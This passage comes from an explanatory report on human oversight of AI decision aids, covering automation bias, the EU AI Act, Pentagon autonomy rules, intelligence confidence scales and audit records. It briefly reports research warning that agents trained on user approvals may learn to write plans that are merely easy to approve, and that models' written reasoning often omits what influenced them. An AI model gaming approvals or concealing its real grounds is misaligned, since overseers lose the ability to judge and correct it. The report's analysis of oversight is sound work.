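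The hospital could hide the tool's output from one analyst for a shift each month while a colleague watches for urgent flags, then compare the analyst's findings with the tool's. This takes staff time, but it also gives the hospital a current estimate of how accurate the analyst is without the tool. New staff need more of these shifts, because an analyst who has used the tool since their first day may never have learned to work without it.

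### Sending only uncertain cases to people

If reviewers are short of time, a system can handle the clear cases itself and pass on the rest. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading versus Standard Double Reading* (2023), by Kristina Lång and colleagues, describes a Swedish breast-screening trial of 80,033 women that used a version of this approach but kept at least one human reader for every scan. An AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, instead of sending every scan to two. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual arrangement. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the results can't be credited to the sorting alone.

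Removing that last reader is riskier, because then nobody sees the errors the AI makes confidently. In Bono's phishing trial, wrong all-clears misled security analysts more than any other mistake. The consequences of an error should also affect which cases go to a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes layered designs in which people monitor routine decisions but must approve those that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people.

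A random sample of the cases nobody reviews can reveal common errors. By the rule of three, a sample of 300 will very probably include a mistake if the system wrongly closes 1 per cent of cases. The same sample is nearly useless for finding rare errors. The hospital's tool leaves 9,881 events unflagged in a typical month, and one of them is an intrusion. Checking 300 at random gives a 3 per cent chance of finding it. Analysts would use the time better by staging intrusions or concentrating their search on the most sensitive servers.

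### What the EU's rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, border control and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

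A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst damage. Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator.

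None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics and law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so organisations now only have to take measures that support this understanding.

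The Act largely does not cover two of the settings in this field. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The high-risk rules probably would not apply to the hospital's tool either, because under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

Even where Article 14 applies, it sets no minimum time per case and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It requires that people can be aware of automation bias, but Skitka's crews still missed unannounced problems after training about it. It also does not specify whether the second person checking a face may see the first person's answer, which accounted for the difference between 9 and 24 per cent in the example above.

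The European Commission has begun to clarify what counts as oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classifying systems, adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't overturn its output in practice. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Article 14, which could settle more of these points.

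### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department, now also known as the Department of War, must show that a weapon performs reliably under realistic conditions, according to the Department of War's summary. The directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as an article in War on the Rocks points out.

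The directive doesn't specify what level of judgement is "appropriate". The US government told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that the term is deliberately flexible, because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. Allies use similar wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". No single review time would suit both a missile defence battery and a planned air strike, but a commander could use the same flexibility to justify a cursory check.

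The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also has a narrow scope, since it excludes cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo therefore seems to fall outside it, and software that only recommends targets might too, although an error in either can lead to an attack.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) expressed concern that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

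### The charge that oversight legitimises bad systems

Some critics think requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies help agencies adopt faulty systems by creating a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame whoever signed off. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

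Some evidence supports the first part of Green's argument. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. The heart-sound trial also supports this part of the argument. Yet policymakers still rely heavily on human review. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone uses them.

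Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it requires oversight in addition to a sound system, not as a substitute for one. It particularly targets risks that remain after providers have met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. That answers Green only if regulators enforce those requirements. Defenders can also reply that imperfect reviewers can still prevent harm. When the heart-sound AI had no reliability left, the physicians were right 58 per cent of the time, whereas in an automatic system nobody would have been there to contradict the AI.

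Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, but thinks armed forces are well placed to do better because they control how their people train and work. Sometimes doing better means preventing human intervention. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots not to touch the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer is more reliable. That example supports removing human control where a machine has a long record on a narrow, repeated task, but it offers little guidance on a first-day target list or an unfamiliar intrusion.

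The legal scholar Nicholson Price would rely less on individual clinicians, who may be tired, to catch each error. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants regulators to test how medical AI performs with minimal supervision, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use. But an audit comes too late for a patient whose case the AI got wrong, and random samples usually miss rare failures.

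Mitchell and colleagues make the more radical criticism that "oversight degrades the overseer". They write about AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and repeatedly ask a user for permission. Users grow tired of approving, lose practice at the work and become less able to notice a bad step. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write plans that are easy to approve.

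The colonoscopy study supports the part about lost practice. The broader claim has weaker support, since much of the evidence comes from developers' own accounts and from a study of brain activity in people writing essays, which didn't measure whether they could catch an AI's errors. The effect of approvals on training is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't test it.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that evaluating search results is different from authorising actions in the middle of a long plan, as users of agents must do. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that no interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long shift. They doubt that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this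 would require.

The hospital can apply Green's demand for evidence on a small scale. Before managers let the tool isolate servers with an analyst's approval, they can run a month-long trial with staged errors and count how many the analyst catches. If the analyst misses most of them, the managers should not count that approval as a safeguard. They could then limit the tool to a milder, easily reversed action, such as blocking a server's outside connections, until a better arrangement passes the same test.

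## Telling the decision-maker how likely and how well supported the claim is

The search of the firewall log raised the likelihood that an intruder controls the hospital's server to 63 per cent. The analyst now has to tell the duty manager, who decides whether to isolate the server. The manager can't see from the number alone that the analyst has searched only one log and hasn't yet opened the backup schedule. These gaps make no difference if the manager has to decide this minute, because 63 per cent is above the threshold of 40. A manager with more time can ask for the backup schedule first, or choose a step that is easy to undo. Intelligence services report likelihood and analytic confidence separately because decision-makers use likelihood to decide whether to act, and analytic confidence mostly to decide whether to wait for more evidence.

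### The American and British scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the American rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. An analyst who gives a likelihood must use one of two sets of seven phrases, and each phrase has a range of percentages. The British equivalent is the Probability Yardstick, in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Police analysts use it too, since the College of Policing's *Delivering effective analysis* describes it as the agreed standard for intelligence analysis in the UK.

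| American phrase (alternative) | Range | British phrase | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance (remote) | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely (highly improbable) | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely (improbable) | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance (roughly even odds) | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely (probable) | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
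| Very likely (highly probable) | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain (nearly certain) | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The same phrase can cover likelihoods that call for different decisions. The hospital should isolate the server if the likelihood of an intrusion is 42 per cent and leave it connected if it is 30, but an American analyst would call the intrusion "unlikely" in both cases. The British phrase for 42 per cent, "realistic possibility", covers a range that happens to start at the hospital's threshold, so it separates the two cases. Another organisation's threshold could fall in the middle of a range, and its manager would then need the number.

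Directive 203 gives no scale for analytic confidence. Analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well they understand the topic. An analyst who uses a level such as "high confidence" must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. Combining the two can confuse a hurried reader, who may remember "high" and "attack" from "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely". The directive also tells analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, to name developments that would change the judgement.

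British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low on three criteria: the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, how to reduce it. At the hospital, the information base is one alert and one log, nobody has yet tested the innocent explanations, and an intruder could be moving to other machines. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) add that a judgement should contain a hypothesis, a likelihood and a time frame, so that events can prove it wrong. "The server may be compromised" does not meet this standard because no discovery would contradict it.

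### How confidence levels came into use

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimates office, explained why analysts need fixed phrases for likelihood. In 1951 his office had called a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent meant about a 65 percent chance, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean a much lower one. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what chance they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

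Kent wrote about likelihood and didn't discuss confidence levels, according to a National Intelligence University critique that ODNI (2024) released under freedom-of-information law. The critique, which covers events up to April 2019, traces confidence levels to statistics. In the 1950s, analysts used them for the margin of error around figures such as Soviet economic output. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with a system close to today's, with percentages for the likelihood of a judgement and letters for confidence in the sources, but later dropped it.

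Analysts used explicit confidence levels more often in the early 2000s, still without defining them. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that this could have meant either that the claim was 90 per cent likely to be true, or that it was about 60 per cent likely and most analysts agreed it was probably right. Few people inside or outside government asked which was meant, and after the invasion the search for the weapons found nothing. Michael Morell, later deputy director of the CIA, wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were.

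In 2004 Congress required the intelligence agencies to evaluate whether their reports properly expressed "uncertainties or confidence". The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, told analysts to state their level of confidence and explain it, but again left the levels undefined. Senior readers complained, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered that the President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Council's products state likelihood and confidence separately. The 2015 directive extended this requirement to all the agencies. That directive is still on ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* list, and later amendments have not changed the scale.

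### Why the critics want to start again

The university's researchers argue that the 2015 rules did not end the confusion. Most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed about how to assign them. All of them put most weight on the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception, so "moderate confidence" could mean different things from one agency to another. Most reports also seemed to be given "moderate" by default, so the label couldn't help readers tell strong judgements from weak ones.

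The critique gives agencies four options. They could keep the levels and improve the guidance, after a trial that could find the new guidance inadequate. They could also rebuild the concept, replace it, or do nothing. The researchers doubted that better guidance would be enough. They suspected that the concept itself was the problem, because analysts had borrowed it from statistics but did not calculate their own levels in a comparable way.

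In one of the critique's examples, the researchers call it nonsensical to judge that a country will almost certainly invade its neighbour tomorrow while having low confidence in that judgement. Yet in 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden told President Bush something very similar about al-Kibar, a Syrian site where analysts believed they had found a nuclear reactor. Hayden had no doubt that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, but he could offer that judgement only "with low confidence" because the CIA had not found the programme's other parts, such as a plant to reprocess the fuel. Bush decided against a strike, reasoning that the policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat and that low confidence made one hard to show.

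### Three things confidence can mean

Friedman and Zeckhauser's account makes sense of what Hayden said. They divide analytic confidence into three parts that can vary separately:

- **reliability of the available evidence**, meaning how far the judgement rests on facts about this case and how little on what the analyst already believed;
- **range of reasonable opinion**, meaning how widely informed people could differ about the likelihood;
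- **responsiveness to new information**, meaning how much the judgement could change with further work in the time available.

Hayden's statement is coherent if "low confidence" refers to the evidence. The CIA was sure of the weapons programme largely because of what it already believed about such reactors. Similarly, the hospital's analyst can be 99.8 per cent sure that a randomly chosen event is harmless without examining it, because intrusions are rare.

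The statement would make much less sense if "low confidence" meant that the next check would probably overturn the judgement. An analyst's likelihood today should equal the average of the likelihoods they expect to hold after the check, since otherwise they should change it now. Suppose an analyst is 97 per cent sure, and a check could reduce that to 30 per cent. The other results can raise it to 100 per cent at most, so the chance of the bad result can't be more than 3/70, or about 4 per cent. An analyst can therefore be almost certain on thin evidence, but can't consistently be almost certain and also expect the next check to overturn the judgement. Using one word for both thin evidence and a likely reversal invites the confusion that the critique describes.

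The search for Osama bin Laden illustrates the other two parts. When President Obama asked how likely it was that bin Laden was in the compound at Abbottabad, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team answered 95 per cent and Morell 60. Asked about the difference, Morell explained that the counterterrorism officers had had a run of recent successes, whereas he had learned from the Iraq estimate to distrust circumstantial evidence. Reporting only the average, 78 per cent, would have hidden that useful exchange. Obama had also asked in autumn 2010 for more ways of finding out who lived there. By spring 2011 the agencies had run out of practical ones, and each week of waiting gave the residents more time to leave. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, responsiveness was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed, and it determined the timing of the raid.

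The three parts matter for different reasons. The threshold formula uses only the likelihood, so weak evidence doesn't by itself make acting worse on average. But many people think it is wrong to harm someone without concrete evidence against that person, which is why courts exclude hearsay even when it might persuade a jury. Responsiveness matters because it determines whether waiting is worthwhile.

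#### Whether officials use the distinction

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested this on 223 national security professionals, mostly military officers, at the US National War College in 2016. Each participant considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the hostage case, the researchers randomly set the likelihood that the hostages were in the compound at either 60 or 75 per cent. They also randomly varied three short statements, which described the evidence as plentiful or scarce, the analysts as in agreement or divided, and the analysts' judgement as likely or unlikely to change with more work.

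Likelihood, disagreement and responsiveness all affected support for acting. The effect of reliable evidence narrowly missed statistical significance. Responsiveness affected willingness to wait at least twice as much as it affected any other answer. On a scale of 1 to 7, support for delay averaged about 5.2 or 5.3 when further work could change the judgement, whether or not the analysts agreed. When further work was unlikely to change it, support for delay averaged 5.0 if the analysts disagreed and 4.3 if they agreed. Participants seem to have considered whether they would learn anything by waiting, and to have taken the analysts' disagreement into account mainly when they wouldn't.

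In another experiment, 1,000 people recruited online estimated the likelihood of political events and rated the three parts separately. They gave all three the same rating only 17 per cent of the time, and the differences followed consistent patterns from question to question. For example, when asked whether Hillary Clinton would become president, people thought that they had good evidence and that further study would change little, but that reasonable people could disagree.

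These results show that people without special training can tell the parts apart and respond to them. Because the scenarios had no right answers, the results don't show whether decisions improve. The professionals also read the three parts in plain sentences, which real intelligence reports seldom provide.

### Labels, words and numbers

Plain sentences may have made the difference. *Probability and confidence* (Duke, 2023) tested the usual labels on readers judging three overseas military operations. Some readers saw only a phrase such as "likely" and a confidence level. Others also saw percentages, either in a table or in the text. In some versions, the percentage range was wider when confidence was lower. In experiments with 275 and 796 people, the percentages helped readers understand the likelihood but not the confidence level. Readers told that confidence was low did not appropriately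 widen their own estimates or adjust their decisions about the operation. When Duke added the source of the analyst's uncertainty in an experiment with 510 people, readers' approval of the operation matched the confidence level better. For the hospital, "we have not checked the backup schedule" is probably more useful than "moderate confidence".

Readers also understand official probability phrases less well than intended. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues built scales from the meanings people already gave to phrases, and readers understood these scales better than the official ones. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), an international study of climate reports, Budescu and colleagues found that readers came closer to the intended meaning when the number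 appeared beside the phrase, where they didn't have to remember it from a table elsewhere in the report.

Phrases can also imply advice that the analyst didn't intend. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999) that people were much more willing to recommend a treatment if there was "some possibility" that it would help than if its success was "quite uncertain", although they took the two phrases to mean about the same probability.

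The British government prefers phrases because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent might seem too precise. That worry is fair, but rounding can also make forecasts less accurate. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events to the ranges that official phrases allow. This reduced accuracy, most of all for the best forecasters. The forecasters answered well-defined questions and could learn from the results, so the finding may not extend to an analyst who has never seen a judgement scored. Even if it doesn't, "about 63 per cent" is no more precise than the calculation behind it, and it is easier to challenge than "likely".

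The American scale is still debated. A recent essay in The Cipher Brief calls for a gauge of probability that is simple for analysts to apply and for their customers to understand.

### When the claim comes from an AI

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how British analysts should present AI-derived intelligence to ministers and senior officials. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. Over seven months from June 2023, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also gave 16 senior officials the output of an invented but technically plausible classifier during a simulated threat to an election.

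The officials questioned the AI's output much more closely than they would other intelligence, and wanted support from sources that people could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The officials' caution may have been correct, since an invented classifier has no track record. They also knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

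Hughes and colleagues recommend reporting in layers, with a main text that makes sense to someone with no technical knowledge and details of the system's performance available to anyone who asks. They also want standard terms for AI's limitations, basic training for decision-makers, short expert briefings before high-stakes meetings, and a formal scheme for accrediting AI systems. The analyst who writes the assessment remains responsible for judging the AI's error rates and taking them into account.

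#### When to mention the AI

Most participants in the study thought a final report usually needs to state only that AI was used, if it mentions AI at all. Too much detail about a tool could overload readers or lead them to give the tool more weight than other sources. But when a conclusion depends on an AI output, an error in that output can invalidate the whole assessment.

To decide whether the manager needs to know about the AI, the analyst can work out the likelihood without it. If nobody had flagged the hospital's event, the likelihood of an intrusion would have started at 0.2 per cent. The unexplained connections in the firewall log would have raised it to only about 2 per cent, assuming they are equally strong evidence for unflagged events. With both the flag and the connections, the likelihood is 63 per cent, so the manager needs to know about the tool and its record. If the assistant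 had only corrected the spelling in the analyst's note, the likelihood would be the same with or without it, and the manager would not need to know about it.

#### The trouble with one rating

The study's advice on summarising a model's performance is less convincing. Analysts would reduce the technical measures to accuracy and historical consistency, then combine these into a single rating of "statistical confidence" that would influence both the likelihood phrase and the confidence statement in the final report. This risks recreating the problem with "moderate confidence" at an earlier stage. The hospital's tool is 99 per cent accurate and could be perfectly consistent from month to month, which would earn it a high rating, yet only 16 per cent of its flags are correct. The decision-maker needs to know how often similar outputs prove true in similar cases.

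#### What has followed

Published standards have changed little since then. The British guidance and standards of March 2025 don't mention AI, and neither does Directive 203. A newer ODNI directive on AI defers to Directive 203 on analytic bias, and a separate standard covers how to cite AI-backed services. In a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, McMahon (2024) asked whether AI could meet Directive 203's standards and suggested it might be time to re-examine them.

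In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis announced plans for AI "coworkers" that would help analysts with basic tasks without doing their thinking for them, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He also said that the agency had recently generated an intelligence report with AI for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as having had no human involvement. Directive 203 calls for the analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgement, which a report produced without an analyst cannot include. Before anyone acts on such a report, a person should examine the evidence and either adopt or reject the judgement.

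### How scores turn into judgements and caveats disappear

Part of the trouble is that vendors use "confidence" for the score a system attaches to its output, while intelligence services use it for how well supported a judgement is. Suppose the hospital's tool marks the flag "intrusion, confidence 90 per cent". The analyst's note reads "flagged by the AI at 90 per cent", the shift supervisor tells the manager that "the AI is 90 per cent confident", and the manager tells the chief executive that "we're 90 per cent sure". Each person has changed only a few words, but a score that meant about a 23 per cent chance of an intrusion at this hospital is now presented as the hospital's own judgement, which nobody there has made.

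Something similar can happen when people pass on likelihoods in words. The American ranges share their end points, so 80 per cent can be called "likely" or "very likely". If 63 per cent is reported as "likely", a reader who takes the phrase at its strongest will read it as 80 per cent and can pass it on as "very likely", which the next reader, doing the same, will read as 95. After those two handovers, the hospital would wipe the server instead of isolating it. The British scale has gaps between its ranges, which help to stop this drift. The first reader would take "likely" to mean at most 75 per cent, and would still pass it on as "likely". Dhami (2018) warns that errors in communicating uncertainty can compound when agencies build on each other's reports.

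Caveats are also the easiest part of a report to cut. In 2004, the British inquiry led by Lord Butler found that several key judgements about Iraq's weapons had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. AI summaries can make this problem worse. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, compared summaries of scientific work written by people with summaries written by language models that have since been superseded. The odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. An analyst who uses AI to put findings into a standard format, as in the Chinese ship case, should therefore compare the caveats in the AI's version with those in the original.

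### Rewriting the server report

Suppose the supervisor sends the manager this message: "The AI is 95% confident that the server has been hacked." The 95% is the share of real intrusions that the tool catches, not the score on tonight's flag. The threshold for wiping the server is also 95%, so a manager who took the message literally could destroy recent patient records. The message also omits the analyst's judgement, the evidence, and the fact that there is more to check.

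A better report would be:

> An intruder probably controls the server, with a likelihood of about 63 per cent. An AI monitoring tool raised the alert at 3 a.m., but only about 16 per cent of its alerts turn out to be real. An analyst then searched the firewall's log and found connections to outside addresses that we can't explain. Our confidence is low because the judgement rests on one alert and one log search. We haven't compared the transfer with the backup schedule or spoken to the employee whose account was in use. If the transfer matched a scheduled backup, the likelihood would fall to about 8 per cent. A second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the log would raise it to about 94 per cent. We can check the schedule in 15 minutes. We advise isolating the server while we check, and not wiping it.

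The 8 per cent comes from dividing the odds of 1.71 by 20, on the assumption that a matching backup is 20 times as common when a flag is false as when it is real. The report leaves out the tool's 90 per cent score because the only evidence of what that score means comes from other customers. Including it would raise the likelihood to about 73 per cent if the score and the log are independent, but would not change the advice.

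Other details belong in a technical note. For example, the analyst assumed that unexplained connections appear in the log for 10 per cent of false flags. If the true figure is between 5 and 20 per cent, the likelihood of an intrusion is between 46 and 77 per cent, which still justifies isolating the server but not wiping it.

The manager may forward only one sentence to the chief executive, so the analyst should write that sentence too and include the main caveat in it: "The server has probably been hacked (about 63 per cent), but we haven't yet ruled out a routine backup." Directive 203 would allow this, because the only thing it bans from a sentence that gives a likelihood is a confidence level.

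## Recording the judgement so that others can audit it

If the duty manager takes the advice and isolates the server at 3.34 a.m., and the transfer turns out to have been a routine backup, the wards that worked on paper overnight will want to know why. A fair answer depends on what the analyst and the manager knew at 3.34, rather than what emerged later. Few people can reconstruct that from memory, so the analyst needs a confidence record, which is a dated note of the claim, the likelihood given, the grounds, the checks made and who made them.

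An auditor is anyone who examines the decision later, such as a colleague, an inspector or a court. From the record, an auditor should be able to work out:

- what the AI system produced, and from which version, settings and data;
- what the analyst saw of that output;
- how likely the analyst thought the claim was before and after each check;
- which checks the analyst ran, and which they left undone;
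- who approved the action;
- what else people knew at the time.

The analyst may not see everything the system produced. For example, the tool might add a note that its training data included no scanners of this type, but the screen might show only a red "90 per cent", with the note two clicks away. An auditor who had only the full output would blame the analyst for ignoring a warning that wasn't on the screen. In the Chinese ship case, the public accounts contain very little of what is on this list, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot misread a clear manifest or went wrong because of the analyst's question.

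### The record for the server

At the moment of decision, the hospital's record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | An intruder controlled server 14 at 3 a.m. on 3 December 2026 |
| System | Network monitoring tool, model version 4.2, standard alert settings |
| Prompt | None for the alert, which is automatic. At 3.06 the analyst typed: "List the evidence for this alert" |
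| Output | "Intrusion, 90 per cent". Full text and a picture of the screen saved |
| Data date | Traffic up to 2.58 a.m.; list of known threats dated 30 November |
| Likelihood before the check | 16 per cent (19 of 119 flags are real in a typical month) |
| Check | 3.10 to 3.25: searched the firewall log and found unexplained outside connections. Assumed to appear in 90 per cent of real intrusions and 10 per cent of false flags |
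| Likelihood after the check | 63 per cent |
| Analytic confidence | Low: one alert and one log search |
| Not yet checked | Backup schedule; the employee whose account was in use |
| Threshold | 40 per cent for isolating, which clinical and security managers agreed on 12 October |
| Action | 3.34: isolate the server, do not wipe it |
| Names | Ines Karlsen, analyst; Tom Whitlock, duty manager, who approved the action |
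| Review | 17 December 2026, using the results of a full examination of the disk |

The claim specifies a machine and a time so that the disk examination can prove it wrong and reviewers can score the judgement later. The model version matters because the vendor may replace the model before anyone reviews the case.

The exact prompt matters because its wording can change the answer. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) calls it a "framing effect" when describing a problem differently changes an AI agent's conclusion, even though the numerical evidence stays the same. So asking an agent to "find signs of the intrusion" may produce a different answer than asking "what explains this traffic?" The paper also points out that the beliefs guiding an agent's choices rarely appear in the decision record, and that users may misjudge them. An analyst can ask an agent what it expects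 to find before giving it the data, and save the reply, though the agent's later behavior may not match it.

An auditor who has both likelihoods and the assumed rates for the log check can redo the calculation. If a later trial puts the rate of false flags at 30 per cent, not 10, the auditor can see that the server should have stayed connected. The auditor can also search for every other record that used the 10 per cent figure. The auditor could do none of this from a note that only read "firewall log supports intrusion".

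The analyst should add new entries without overwriting old ones. Suppose at 3.50 the backup schedule shows a transfer of the same size to the same destination. The likelihood falls to 8 per cent, and the manager reconnects the server. An auditor who saw only the 8 per cent would think it was reckless to isolate the server. With both entries, the auditor can see that isolating it was right on the evidence at 3.34. The auditor can also make the better criticism that the analyst could have started with the backup schedule, since it takes no longer to read than the firewall log.

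Other people also have to be able to find the record. The analyst who noticed changes at the Minab school in 2019 wrote them down in a tool with no link to the official target database. At the hospital, the server's entry in the equipment inventory should link to the record, because the next person to investigate that server will look there.

### Machine logs and human reasons

Software can fill in much of the table, including the version, the prompt, the output, the times and the account that approved the action, but it can't record what the analyst believed. A log may show that the firewall search was open for 15 minutes, but the analyst could have been searching carefully or away from the desk. The analyst's note that the search found something is equally weak evidence if no log shows that the search took place. The log and the note are much stronger together because an auditor can check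 each against the other.

Saving the AI's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because models often leave out what influenced their answers. *Reasoning for No Reason* reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also found this when they gave models misleading hints. The text is still worth saving as evidence of what the analyst could read.

### American rules on sources and AI

US intelligence agencies have had rules on citing sources since 2007. The current version is ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206), from January 2015. It requires an endnote wherever a judgement or its confidence level depends on a source. The endnote should cite the most original source suitable for use. In a report like the one on the Chinese ship, it would cite the cargo manifest rather than the chatbot's account of it. The directive also strongly encourages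 a short statement of how good the sources are as a group and which of them corroborate or conflict with each other.

The directive covers only the types of finished report that agencies designate. In a crisis, an agency may issue a report without its sources if it reissues the report with them within 30 days. The reissued version helps a later inquiry, but a boarding would be over by then. Agencies must keep a record of any source that could disappear, such as a chat transcript, for at least a year. This rule predates today's chatbots, but its wording fits a saved session with one.

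Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, signed on 2 December 2024, applies these requirements to public and commercial information and adds instructions for citing AI. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 document that was not public. A Pangea Research guide that quotes the standard explains that AI tools are treated as sources, so readers need enough information to judge how far to trust them. For a chatbot's summary, that includes the model version and the prompt. For software that identifies objects in images, it includes the training data, the accuracy rate and the score above which the analyst accepted a result.

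A checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01* also lists precision and recall among the figures to document. Precision is the share of a tool's flags that are real, and recall is the share of real cases it catches. The hospital's tool has a precision of 16 per cent and a recall of 95 per cent. Citing both would make it hard to repeat the supervisor's mistake of presenting the 95 per cent as the likelihood of an intrusion.

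The standard also covers data obtained through an intermediary. If a commercial platform repackages other people's data, the citation should include who created the data, where they are held and what the platform changed. The requirements are strictest for finished assessments. Pangea Research says internal databases need only well-kept descriptive information, not formal citations. This saves a great deal of work, but a later decision may rely on an old database entry, as the strike in Minab did.

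ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as Directive 505, governs the AI systems themselves. Agencies must be able to audit their AI and do so periodically, track where each model came from, and keep inputs and outputs traceable as far as practicable. Staff remain responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and must be able to challenge and reject its findings. Agencies should tell anyone who receives data that AI produced or "substantially influenced" about its role, for example with a watermark, unless operational or security reasons prevent it. Because of that exception, a missing watermark doesn't prove that no AI was involved.

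Most of Directive 505 doesn't apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified, on the same terms as everyone else and within the law and its own policies. So an analyst who asks a free chatbot to explain a shipping term may leave no record under the directive. The exemption would not cover an analyst who broke security rules by pasting classified intercepts into the same chatbot.

These rules cover the sources, the tool and who is accountable. They don't require the analyst to record the likelihood before and after each check, or the threshold for acting, which make up most of what matters in the hospital's table.

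### European rules on logs

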